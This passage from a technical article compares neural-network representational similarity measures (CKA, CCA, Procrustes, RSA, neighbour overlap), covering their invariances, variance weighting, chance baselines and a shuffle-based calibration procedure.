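The order flips at an $\alpha$ of about 0.97, and at $\alpha = 0.5$, $Y_1$ leads by 0.95 to 0.80. The ranking therefore depends on the researcher's choice of $\alpha$, which the activations don't determine.

Full whitening also reverses CKA's ranking, because it removes the variance weights that distinguish CKA from CCA. In the example, one CKA score rises from 0.78 to 1.00 and the other falls from 0.99 to 0.50.

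SVCCA's scores depend on its variance cut-off. At the usual 99 per cent, it keeps both components of every network and gives the same scores as mean CCA. At 90 per cent, it drops $u_2$ from $X$ and $u_3$ from $Y_2$, and both pairs score 1.

### Should a measure ignore variance?

The argument for ignoring invertible linear maps is that the next layer can undo them. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) multiplied each unit's activation in three trained image classifiers by a random factor between 0 and 2, then adjusted the weights so that the next layer undoes the rescaling exactly. Each rescaled copy therefore computes the same function as its original. The table gives the average similarity between the penultimate layers of original and copy, over 50 random rescalings and 25,000 images. The CKA scores are corrected for small-sample inflation.

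| Measure | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.908 | 0.902 | 0.935 |
| NBS | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.956 |
| RSA | 0.841 | 0.908 | 0.958 |

Mean CCA and PWCCA would be exactly 1 in every column. The other measures are below 1 and rank the pairs differently, even though the three pairs are equally similar in function. CKA is higher for the ResNet pair than for the DenseNet pair, while NBS and RSA are lower. These shortfalls are small compared with the differences between unrelated networks, since two different architectures in the same study have a CKA of only 0.36 to 0.54. They also depend on the range of factors that Armenta chose, and factors closer to 1 would bring every score closer to 1.

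Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should take variance into account. They point out that some linear maps of the input change how training proceeds, because even in a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the directions of largest input variance. Networks trained from different random starting weights also end up with similar large principal components, so the variances carry information that recurs across networks. A measure that ignores variance scores two networks that match only in their large components the same as two that match only in their small ones.

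In an experiment with ten Transformer translation models, Kornblith and colleagues tried to match each sublayer of one model to its counterpart in another. They used activations from just before and just after a step that multiplies each channel by its own learned factor. Linear CKA found the right counterpart 78.6 per cent of the time before the step and 95.6 per cent after it. Mean CCA scored 85.3 per cent both times, because the step is an invertible linear map and such maps do not change CCA. The learned factors therefore held information that helped to identify the layers, but CCA discards it.

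A perfect CCA score also doesn't show whether the next layer has undone the map. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) considers models that have one set of embeddings for inputs and another, called unembeddings, for possible outputs. In its example, two models' embeddings differ by one invertible map and their unembeddings by another, so mean CCA is 1 for both sets. But the maps may not cancel, in which case the models make different predictions. The paper's own measure uses each set in combination with the other and can tell the models apart.

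*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi) gives a reason to expect strict and permissive measures to conflict less when tasks are hard. Its theorem covers two networks whose activations match up to a linear map in two adjacent layers. A nonlinearity such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, lies between these layers and puts a kink in each unit's response. A linear map cannot remove a kink, so the kinks of the two networks must line up, and every unit the task uses must have a partner in the other network. If the task requires at least $m$ such units in a layer of width $d$, at least a fraction $m/d$ of the units match one to one. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice of measure matters little for sufficiently hard tasks.

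That conclusion is too strong for CKA and Procrustes distance. With ReLU, the theorem matches units only up to a separate rescaling of each one, which is the change Armenta made. Two networks can therefore meet the theorem's conditions and have a mean CCA of 1 but a CKA of 0.90. Redundant units are another problem, because duplicating a unit and splitting its outgoing weights between the copies preserves the network's function but makes that unit's pattern count for more in CKA.

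### Layers with at least as many units as inputs

Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure ignoring all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Let $X$ and $Y$ be $n\times p$ matrices, with one row per input and one column per unit. Suppose that $p\ge n$, that each matrix has linearly independent rows, and that $s$ is any measure that ignores invertible linear maps of its first argument. Then $s(X,Z)=s(Y,Z)$ for every third representation $Z$.

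The proof constructs a map that turns $X$ into $Y$. Add $p-n$ rows below $X$ to complete it to an invertible square matrix $X'$, and complete $Y$ to $Y'$ in the same way. The matrix $A=X'^{-1}Y'$ is invertible, and $X'A=Y'$. The first $n$ rows of this equation say that $XA=Y$, so

$$s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(Y,Z).$$

With that many independent units, every possible pattern over the inputs is some weighted sum of the units, even in a network that has learned nothing.

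In the example, the four inputs allow only three independent patterns with mean zero, and $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ can be those three. $X$ lacks $u_3$ and $Y_2$ lacks $u_2$, so their mean CCA is 0.50. If each network gains a third unit that carries its missing pattern with a variance of only 0.01, mean CCA rises to 1.00, while linear CKA stays at 0.988.

Real layers can have more units than the dataset has inputs. A convolutional layer with 64 filters and a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 units, while CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, has 50,000 training images. If the activations of such layers have full rank, mean CCA between any two of them is 1. We then can't learn anything about the networks from a disagreement with CKA, because CCA gives every pair the same score. Linear predictivity has the same problem when the layer used for prediction is this wide and the researcher tests the fit on the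 same inputs used to make it.

The theorem doesn't apply to measures that ignore only rotations, since a rotation preserves every distance between inputs and most pairs of representations differ in those distances. It may not apply to SVCCA either, because removing low-variance components breaks the full linear invariance. The theorem holds only once the number of units reaches the number of inputs, but CCA scores already rise as the number of units approaches that point.

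### From distances to neighbours

Neighbour overlap and the usual form of RSA instead discard the exact sizes of the distances between inputs. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) order measures by how much of this information they use. When no two distances are equal, each row of the table below determines all the rows beneath it, but lower rows do not determine higher ones.

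| Information about the inputs | A measure that needs nothing more |
|---|---|
| All distances | Procrustes distance without rescaling |
| Distances up to a common factor | Linear CKA, NBS |
| Squared distances up to a factor and an added constant | RSA with Pearson's correlation |
| Order of all distances, from shortest to longest | RSA with Spearman's correlation |
| For each input, the ranking of all others by distance | Neighbour overlap at every $k$ |
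| For each input, the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours | Neighbour overlap at one $k$ |

The RSA entries assume squared Euclidean distances. CKA belongs in the table because centring a matrix of these distances gives, up to a constant factor, the matrix of inner products that CKA starts from.

The distances between all inputs determine their ranking, and that ranking determines each input's nearest neighbours. An example from Shi and colleagues' proof shows that the neighbours do not determine the ranking. Four inputs sit at the corners of a near-rectangle with sides of length 1 and a top edge of length 2. The bottom edge is 2.1 long in one network and 1.9 in the other. From every corner, the other three come in the same order of distance in both networks, so neighbour overlap is 1 at any $k$. But the bottom edge is longer than the top edge in the first network and shorter in the second,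 and the two diagonals also swap places in the ranking, so Spearman's correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.89.

CCA does not belong in this table, because sharing a linear subspace neither implies nor follows from sharing neighbours. In the toy networks, A and C have a mean CCA of 1.00, yet no input has the same nearest neighbour in both. A and B have a mean CCA of only 0.50, yet every input has the same nearest neighbour in both.

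### Bending the distances

Since neighbour overlap uses only the order of distances, any change that preserves the order leaves it alone. Shi and colleagues use this to construct pairs with perfect neighbour overlap and very low CKA. They scale each input's activations to length one and then replace every squared distance $D$ by

$$D_\beta = 2-2e^{-\beta D/2}.$$

This function always increases with $D$, so it preserves the order of all distances and every neighbour set. For large $\beta$, however, it pushes nearly all distances towards the same value. With $\beta=10$, squared distances of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.84, 1.99 and 2.00.

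CKA between the original and the bent representation is close to 1 for small $\beta$. As $\beta$ grows, it approaches

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}}{n-1}},$$

where PR, the participation ratio, is the effective number of directions along which the original inputs vary and $n$ is the number of inputs. With ten effective directions and 1,024 inputs, the limit is about 0.10. Two networks can thus agree on every neighbour of every input, and on the complete order of distances, with a CKA that most readers would take for no similarity at all.

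Such a bend can arise from training. Shi and colleagues analyse a simplified model of contrastive learning, in which a network learns to place related inputs close together. Two learners with different loss functions recover the same relation between the inputs, but one learner's squared distances are a bent version of the other's, with the same kind of formula as above. In simulations with $2^{34}$ training examples, the two learners gave exactly the same order of distances among eight test inputs in 94 of 96 pairs of runs. Their distances still differed after $2^{40}$ examples, even when each set was divided by its mean.

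Random errors in the distances have a different effect. Suppose that the distances in the second network are an increasing function $\varphi$ of those in the first, plus independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. Shi and colleagues prove that, for many inputs,

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\mathrm{CKA}\ \text{with the bend alone}}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\varsigma^2}},$$

where $\varsigma$ is the overall spread of the bent distances after centring. Errors a tenth as large as the spread lower CKA by only half a per cent. They can do far more damage to neighbour overlap, which depends on how many inputs cross the boundary between an input's $k$ nearest neighbours and the rest. In a large set of inputs, many lie just on either side of that boundary, and small errors are enough to swap them. A bend therefore lowers CKA and spares neighbour overlap, while small errors do the reverse.

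The same study gives evidence that bends do not explain every disagreement of this kind. Shi and colleagues took 136 pairs of a vision model and a language model and predicted the squared distances in one from those in the other, first with a straight line and then with a curve that could take any increasing shape. The curve explained a median of only 0.04 per cent more of the mismatch in the middle layers, and 0.12 per cent more in the last layer. Nearly everything the straight line left unexplained in these pairs was therefore disagreement about which inputs are far apart. A bend could lower CKA in principle, but it cannot be what lowers it here.

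### Perfect scores and intermediate scores

If two networks agree exactly on a measure, they also agree exactly on any measure that ignores more of the same information. When linear CKA is exactly 1, both networks have the same order of distances and the same neighbour sets, so a single neighbour set that differs proves that CKA is below 1. Similarly, two networks that match after a rotation have a mean CCA of 1, because CCA allows rotations and other invertible linear maps.

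Real networks almost never agree exactly, and scores below 1 carry no such guarantee. For example, $X$ and $Y_2$ have a CKA of 0.99. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, $u_1$ takes only two values, which split the inputs into halves, and $u_2$ and $u_3$ vary evenly and independently within each half. An input's ten nearest neighbours then lie in its own half in both networks, but $u_2$ determines which inputs they are in $X$, while $u_3$ determines this in $Y_2$. On average, the two lists of neighbours share only 10/499 of their members, an overlap of 0.02. $X$ and $Y_1$ have an overlap of 1.00, although their CKA is only 0.78.

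Shi and colleagues give a more extreme case. With a fixed number of inputs, linear CKA between two independent representations tends to 1 as the layers get wider, while their neighbour overlap stays at chance.

A weaker guarantee exists for networks that nearly agree, but it requires knowing the distances themselves. If each of an input's distances to the other inputs differs between the two networks by less than half the gap between the distances to its $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th nearest neighbours, its set of $k$ nearest neighbours must be the same in both. Adding more inputs narrows these gaps, so in a large test set the condition holds for few inputs, however high the CKA is.

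## Why do measures with the same invariances still disagree?

Linear CKA and Procrustes distance have the same invariances, so they agree on which pairs of networks are perfectly similar. They can still disagree about every other pair, because invariances don't determine how quickly a score falls as two networks become less alike. For Khaous and Wisniewski's 16 speech representations without controls, the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.78.

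### Squared and unsquared singular values

Both scores come from the matrix $X^\top Y$, which holds the inner product of every unit in one network with every unit in the other. Its singular values $s_1, s_2, \dots$ measure how strongly the two networks share successive patterns of activity over the inputs. As Harvey and colleagues point out in their work on Procrustes and NBS, the formulas differ in the matrix norm:

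$$\mathrm{NBS}=\frac{\sum_i s_i}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_X)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_Y)}},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_X^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_Y^2)}}.$$

If both networks share a principal component with variance $\lambda$, its singular value is proportional to $\lambda$, so it adds an amount proportional to $\lambda$ to the sum in NBS and to $\lambda^2$ to the sum in CKA. A component with ten times the variance of another counts ten times as much in NBS and a hundred times as much in CKA.

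Squaring also penalises imperfect matches, even when both networks are whitened so that all their components have equal variance. The singular values are then the canonical correlations, NBS is their mean, and CKA is the mean of their squares. A pair of networks with canonical correlations of 1 and 0 scores 0.50 on both measures. A pair with correlations of 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.60 on NBS but 0.36 on CKA. CKA therefore ranks one exact match above two moderate ones, while NBS ranks them the other way round. Without whitening, the variances usually matter more than this penalty, because they can differ by orders of magnitude.

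### Replacing components by noise

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derive how each score changes when noise replaces a single principal component. The representation is $X=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, where $u_i$ is component $i$'s pattern over the inputs, $v_i$ is its direction in the space of units, and $\lambda_i=\sigma_i^2$ is proportional to its variance. In the altered copy $\tilde X_k$, a random pattern $w$ of equal length replaces $u_k$.

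In the coordinates given by the directions $v_i$, the matrix $X^\top\tilde X_k$ has the entries

$$\sigma_i\sigma_j\langle u_i,\tilde u_j\rangle .$$

For every column except the $k$-th, this is $\lambda_i$ on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, because principal components are uncorrelated. Column $k$ contains the overlaps $\langle u_i,w\rangle$, which are typically about $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ inputs. If we treat them as zero, the remaining singular values are the $\lambda_i$ with $i\ne k$. The replacement leaves all variances unchanged, so the denominators are simple too:

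$$\mathrm{NBS}(X,\tilde X_k)\approx\frac{\sum_{i\ne k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}(X,\tilde X_k)\approx\frac{\sum_{i\ne k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Cloos and colleagues checked these approximations on five sets of recordings from monkey brains, replacing one component at a time. As predicted, NBS fell in proportion to the variance of the lost component, and CKA fell in proportion to the square of that variance.

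Dividing one loss by the other shows which measure reacts more strongly:

$$\frac{1-\mathrm{CKA}}{1-\mathrm{NBS}}\approx\frac{\lambda_k}{\bar\lambda},\qquad \bar\lambda=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

Here $\bar\lambda$ is an average variance that gives more weight to strong components. Losing a component lowers CKA more than it lowers NBS if the component's variance is above $\bar\lambda$, and less if it is below.

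The same argument applies to several components at once, and measures can then rank two altered copies in opposite orders. Suppose $X$ has one component of variance 8 and ten of variance 1. One copy replaces the large component with a pattern unrelated to anything in $X$, and another replaces all ten small components with such patterns.

| Measure | Large component lost | Ten small components lost |
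|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 10/74 ≈ 0.14 | 64/74 ≈ 0.86 |
| NBS | 10/18 ≈ 0.56 | 8/18 ≈ 0.44 |

The copy that keeps only the large component is much closer to the original under CKA, but the copy that keeps the ten small components is closer under NBS, and therefore under Procrustes. This happens because CKA depends on the squared variance of each component, while NBS depends on the variance itself. The small components have more total variance than the large one (10 against 8) but a much smaller sum of squared variances (10 against 64). With one component of variance $a$ and $m$ components of variance 1, the measures give opposite orders whenever $m$ lies between $a$ and $a^2$. For $a=8$, that is 9 to 63 small components.

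Harvey and colleagues' 2023 results let us check that the weighting alone causes this reversal. If we give CKA the square roots of $K_X$ and $K_Y$, it adds up variances instead of squared variances. The result never exceeds NBS, and it equals NBS when the two square roots commute. They commute here, so CKA gives 0.56 and 0.44, the same as NBS.

### Recurrent networks and monkey recordings

Cloos and colleagues also examined how much the choice of measure matters when comparing networks with brains. They trained recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry information between steps, on a task that monkeys had performed. In the task, a cue indicates whether to report the colour or the motion of a field of moving dots. One set of recordings came from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex and another from the frontal eye field, a region involved in controlling gaze. The networks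 had three types of architecture and three types of nonlinearity.

The measures disagreed about which networks were most similar to the same recording and whether the networks did better than two baselines. One baseline compares two separate groups of neurons from the same recording. The other averages the recording over all trials and conditions, which preserves each neuron's typical time course but removes everything that depends on the colour, the motion or the cue. Variance weighting explains only part of the conflict, because the comparison also included linear regression, which has different invariances.

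Cloos and colleagues used synthetic data to test what a high score guarantees. They started with random noise in the same shape as a recording and adjusted it by gradient ascent until its similarity to the recording was close to 1. During this process, they trained linear classifiers to read task information, such as the cue, from the synthetic data.

For the prefrontal recording, the score at which the synthetic data held most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. This score also varied between recordings. With angular Procrustes (one minus the angle as a share of 90 degrees), about 0.5 was enough for the prefrontal data, but the frontal eye field data needed more than 0.8. For the frontal eye field, data optimised for CKA or for unregularised regression never matched the recording's own classification accuracy, even with scores close to 1. Cross-validated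 regression with a penalty on large weights had the same problem at some penalty strengths.

Measures with the same invariances disagree partly because they differ in how sensitive they are to a recording's weaker principal components. As scores rose, the synthetic data acquired the strongest component first under every measure. They acquired weaker ones at moderate scores under angular Procrustes but only at very high scores under CKA. In a reference dataset with two components, this difference disappeared when both had about the same variance. Random Gaussian data with the same component variances as a recording closely reproduced the pattern, so it depends on those variances and not on anything else about neural activity.

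Some of the synthetic datasets allowed better classification than the original recording. Cloos and colleagues suspected that optimisation had removed noise, but deleting the recording's weakest components did not produce the same improvement, so the result remains unexplained. They acknowledge that the order of acquisition depends on the optimiser as well as the measure. The noise-replacement test avoids this problem because it involves no optimisation, and it shows the same contrast between CKA and Procrustes. Ding and colleagues found CKA similarly insensitive when they deleted weak components from trained networks.

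Optimised noise shows what is possible at a high score, but trained networks may not behave the same way. A network that performs the dots task must encode the cue somewhere, whatever its CKA with a brain recording. Still, the experiment shows that a high CKA score on its own is not evidence that a network encodes the cue as the brain does.

### How far one score limits the other

Cloos and colleagues then optimised synthetic data towards many pairs of target scores to map which pairs are possible. For the frontal eye field recording, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not vice versa. The same was true of Procrustes and unregularised regression, whereas cross-validated, penalised regression scores could vary independently of Procrustes scores.

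This asymmetry does not always hold. In a representation with one component of variance 100 and 900 components of variance 1, losing all the small components gives a CKA of 0.92 and an NBS of 0.10, which is the kind of mismatch Cloos and colleagues describe. But losing the large component gives a CKA of 0.08 and an NBS of 0.90. A high Procrustes score therefore guarantees a high CKA only if that score is very close to perfect or if a few components carry much of the variance.

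Harvey and colleagues (2023) derived limits that hold for any pair. If $K_X$ and $K_Y$ both have rank $r$, meaning that each network's activity varies along $r$ independent directions, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{r}\le \mathrm{NBS}^2\le r\cdot\mathrm{CKA}.$$

These limits are loose. With 11 directions, a CKA of 0.9 guarantees only that NBS is at least 0.29. In simulations with random matrices, the two scores often differed by a factor of two or three, and Harvey and colleagues concluded that researchers should not expect them to behave similarly in practice. Random matrices may exaggerate the disagreement, since the rank correlation of 0.78 for speech representations indicates considerable agreement.

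For a fixed number of inputs, Procrustes must approach a perfect score as CKA approaches 1, but it can do so slowly. If two representations each have one large component and ten small ones of variance 1, and share only the large one, their NBS can be only 0.91 when their CKA is 0.999.

### Scores as agreement between decoders

The choice of weighting also has an interpretation in terms of what a later layer or brain region could read out. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, consider a linear decoder that tries to reproduce a target $z$, with one value per input, from a weighted sum of the units. It chooses its weights $w$ to maximise

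$$\frac1n z^\top Xw-\frac12 w^\top G w .$$

The first term is larger when the readout $Xw$ lines up with the target. The second is a penalty, and the matrix $G$ determines what is penalised. The best weights are $w^*=\frac1n G^{-1}X^\top z$. Fitting this decoder to each of two networks for the same target gives two readouts, and their inner product measures how well they agree. This inner product is then averaged over random targets with uncorrelated values of equal variance, and normalised to run from 0 to 1.

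If the penalty depends only on the size of the weights, the result is exactly linear CKA. This penalty keeps the weights small, so a component of variance $\lambda$ appears in the readout with a strength proportional to $\lambda$. The same happens in both networks, so a shared component contributes $\lambda^2$. If the penalty depends on the size of the readout instead, the decoder can use large weights to amplify weak components. All components then count equally, and the result is the mean of the squared canonical correlations. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\ell$ on the squared weights to the usual prediction error, lies between these two cases.

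The table applies these decoders to the earlier example with one component of variance 8 and ten of variance 1.

| Decoder | Strength of a component in the readout | Large component lost | Ten small components lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost on the readout (CCA, squared) | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Ridge, $\ell=1$ | $\lambda/(\lambda+1)$ | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Ridge, $\ell=10$ | $\lambda/(\lambda+10)$ | 0.29 | 0.71 |
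| Cost on the weights (CKA) | $\lambda$ | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The order flips at a penalty of about 3.6. Whether the penalty should be above or below that value depends on whether the weak components carry usable information or mostly noise. Amplifying them can make a measure unstable. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that CCA is sensitive to small perturbations when a representation's strongest and weakest directions differ greatly in variance.

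The interpretation also explains how the synthetic data could reach a high CKA without the task information. CKA averages over random targets, including many arbitrary labellings of the inputs, while an experimenter usually cares about one or two targets. In the example, CKA can be 0.86 even when the representations don't agree at all on any target that follows one of the ten lost patterns. Harvey and colleagues suggest instead reporting the best or worst case over all targets, or choosing targets that matter for a particular comparison.

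Procrustes is not an average of this kind, but the same paper proves that when both representations are normalised to match the decoder's cost, a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average squared difference between readouts. The converse is guaranteed only if the two matrices of inner products differ along few directions. This theorem is consistent with the asymmetry that Cloos and colleagues found, but it concerns the absolute difference between readouts, whereas CKA also divides by the size of each network's readouts. In the example with 900 small components, those readouts are so weak on average that a small absolute difference is enough to lower CKA to 0.08.

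### Differences in scaling, centring and names

Some measures that look different are the same calculation. The equality between Procrustes and NBS follows from expanding the squared distance:

$$\min_Q\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F^2=\mathrm{tr}(K_X)+\mathrm{tr}(K_Y)-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_* .$$

The best rotation makes the overlap between the networks equal to the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$. The matrix $K_X^{1/2}K_Y^{1/2}$ has the same non-zero singular values, so NBS gets the same sum from relations between inputs without fitting a rotation.

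Procrustes and NBS always rank individual pairs identically, but they can rank averages over several pairs in opposite orders. Suppose one group contains two pairs with NBS scores of 1.0 and 0.5, and another contains two pairs that both score 0.8. The second group has the higher average NBS, 0.80 against 0.75, but the first has the higher average angular Procrustes score, 0.67 against 0.59. When two papers disagree for this reason, the disagreement adds no information about the networks beyond what either set of scores already contains.

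RSA and CKA are also closer than their separate literatures suggest. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, shows that they largely coincide once RSA includes a centring step. The squared Euclidean distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}.$$

The squared Euclidean distance between the representations of inputs $i$ and $j$ is $K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$, where $K$ is the matrix of inner products. Centring the distance matrix subtracts the mean of every row and every column, which removes $K_{ii}$, constant along a row, and $K_{jj}$, constant down a column. This leaves $-2$ times the centred matrix of inner products, and the cosine between two such matrices is linear CKA. If one whitens both representations first, the same cosine gives a similarity measure based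 on CCA.

Leaving out the centring can change the result substantially. Suppose one network has a single unit with activations 1, −1 and 0 on three inputs, and another has a single unit with activations 1, 1 and −2. The units are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances between the three pairs of inputs are (4, 1, 1) in one network and (0, 9, 9) in the other. The cosine between these two vectors is 1/3, while their Pearson correlation is −1. Williams (2025) states in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* that no arrangement of three points in a plane can bring the uncentred cosine below 1/3, so even maximally dissimilar networks appear somewhat alike.

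Centring can thus change how networks rank, even though it is a small step in the code. When Cloos and colleagues optimised CKA and RSA scores jointly, RSA based on either the uncentred cosine or a correlation was mostly independent of CKA. With centring, the cosine version matched CKA exactly. The effects can be much milder in brain data. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), replacing RSA with CKA raised the scores of a higher visual region and lowered those of early visual areas, but the two sets of scores correlated at 0.91 across the brain. The study attributes the shift to CKA's emphasis on dominant components.

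Names can hide both equivalence and difference. The RV coefficient, which Gröger and colleagues describe separately from linear CKA, compares the same centred matrices of inner products, and with its standard normalisation the formula is identical. The effective number of shared dimensions (ENSD), another measure that Harvey and colleagues include in their decoding framework, equals linear CKA multiplied by

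$$\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y},$$

where PR is the participation ratio, or effective number of directions, of each network. ENSD can therefore rank a pair of high-dimensional networks above a pair with a higher CKA.

Twelve variants are called CKA, but no simple rescaling converts them all into one another, as Cloos and colleagues found in their review of published code when they compared variants on 100 pairs of synthetic datasets. Taking the arccosine of a score preserves the order of pairs, but changing the kernel or the statistical estimator may change it. For example, CKA with a Gaussian kernel amounts to linear CKA on distances transformed so that large ones level off, much like the distances in Shi and colleagues' construction.

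In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, Williams advises neuroscientists to report several measures, because no single one can capture everything that matters about a brain. This works only if the measures differ in substance. Linear CKA, the RV coefficient and centred RSA with squared Euclidean distances and cosine similarity all give the same number, so reporting all three adds no information.

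## Can sample size and the search over layers reverse a ranking?

CKA and Procrustes weight principal components differently, and more data would not remove the resulting disagreement. Limited data adds another source of disagreement, because even two unrelated networks rarely score exactly zero. This chance score depends on the measure, the number of inputs and the networks themselves, so a pair can rank higher because its chance score is higher.

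### Scores of unrelated networks

A chance baseline is the average score over many shuffles of one representation's rows. Each shuffle pairs every input in the first network with a random input in the second, which destroys the correspondence between the two networks but keeps the arrangement of points within each.

For neighbour overlap, an input's $k$ neighbours in the shuffled network are a random draw from the other $n-1$ inputs, so on average a share $k/(n-1)$ of them match its neighbours in the other network. With $k=10$ and 1,024 inputs, the baseline is 0.0098 for every pair of networks, regardless of width.

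The baseline of linear CKA differs between pairs. Shi and colleagues give its exact value:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1},\qquad \mathrm{PR}_X=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the $i$-th principal component of $X$, and PR is again the participation ratio, or effective dimension. It equals $r$ if $r$ components share the variance equally and is close to 1 if one component has nearly all of it. The formula follows from averaging $K_Y$ over all shuffles. The averaged matrix has one value on the diagonal and another off it, and its inner product with $K_X$ is $\mathrm{tr}(K_X)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_Y)/(n-1)$. Dividing by the norms of $K_X$ and $K_Y$ gives the baseline.

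Wide layers can have a high baseline CKA even if they contain only noise. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 units. An approximation they quote gives a CKA of 0.07 for 10 units and 0.71 for 250,000.

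Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated representations for the other measures too:

| Measure | Score of unrelated representations |
|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | $k/(n-1)$ at every width |
| RSA | near zero at every width |
| Linear CKA, Procrustes | rises with width |
| Mean CCA | rises until the number of units reaches the number of inputs, then falls |
| PWCCA | near its maximum once there are as many units as inputs |
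| SVCCA with a fixed number of components | hardly changes with width |

In very wide layers, mean CCA stays at 1 when the canonical correlations are averaged over the directions that the inputs allow, as the theorem on wide layers implies. It falls only if their sum is divided by the number of units instead.

### A reversal with 1,024 inputs

Suppose that two pairs of networks process the same 1,024 inputs. Both networks in pair 1 have an effective dimension of 20, and both in pair 2 have one of 200. To correct their CKA scores, subtract the baseline $b$ and rescale so that a perfect score stays at 1:

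$$\frac{0.30-0.02}{1-0.02}\approx0.29,\qquad \frac{0.40-0.20}{1-0.20}\approx0.25.$$

| | Raw CKA | Chance baseline | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Pair 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Pair 2 ranks first before the correction and second after it. If both pairs had the same baseline, the correction could not change their order. Pairs tested on the same inputs with the same $k$ have the same mean baseline for neighbour overlap, so correcting for it never reorders them.

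The raw order also depends on the number of inputs. Let $c$ be the CKA that a pair would have with unlimited inputs, and let both of its networks have effective dimension $\gamma$ over all possible inputs. If the activation vectors all have about the same length, the expected score is approximately

$$\mathrm{CKA}_n\approx\frac{c+\gamma/n}{1+\gamma/n}.$$

In this case the correction recovers $c$. For the example, $c$ is about 0.29 and 0.25, and $\gamma$ is about 20 and 249, slightly more than the values measured on 1,024 inputs. The formula then gives these raw scores:

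| Inputs | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The order flips at about 5,100 inputs, although the networks have not changed. The formula also shows why scores are inflated even for networks that are truly similar. For a simple Gaussian model, Gröger and colleagues prove that CKA approaches 1 as layers get wider, whatever the networks' true similarity.

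### Why the best of many layer pairs favours deep models

Researchers who report the highest score over all layer pairs give deep models more chances. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. Even if all layers are unrelated, the highest of 2,304 scores will tend to be above the highest of 144. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum over $M$ pairs is at most

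$$\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ describes its random spread and $C$ is a constant. The bound holds even when the scores of neighbouring layers are correlated, though correlation reduces the effective number of attempts.

With many inputs, searching more layer pairs raises the maximum score only slightly by chance. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum would lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 144 pairs and 3.4 for 2,304. With 1,024 inputs, the debiased form of CKA, which has a chance baseline of zero, has a standard deviation of 0.0014 after shuffling, so the deeper models would gain about 0.001 from their extra pairs.

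A larger distortion arises when ordinary CKA has different baselines at different layers. Suppose the two pairs in the example are layer pairs from the same two models. The search would pick the second because its raw score of 0.40 is higher, even though the first has the stronger relation. With more layers, a deep model is more likely to include one with a high effective dimension.

### Calibration by shuffling

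Gröger and colleagues correct for the baseline and the search together by repeating the whole analysis on shuffled inputs. For a maximum over layers, the procedure is:

1. Compute the similarity of every layer pair and record the maximum, $T$.
2. Draw one random order of the inputs and apply it to every layer of the second model. Using the same order throughout preserves the relations among that model's layers.
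3. Recompute all layer pairs and record the new maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times, with a new random order each time.
5. Put the observed maximum and the shuffled maxima in one list and sort it. At a significance level of 5 per cent with 200 shuffles, the threshold $\tau$ is the 191st of the 201 values, counting from the smallest.
6. Report the calibrated score

$$T_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

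The p-value is the share of the 201 values that are at least as high as $T$, counting $T$ itself. The steps for comparing only one pair of layers are the same, but without taking a maximum. The calibrated score is slightly lower than in the example because it uses the threshold instead of the mean baseline.

Unrelated models get a positive calibrated score at most 5 per cent of the time if every pairing of the inputs is equally likely. Inputs that come in groups, such as several frames of one video, violate this condition, so the shuffles must preserve the groups.

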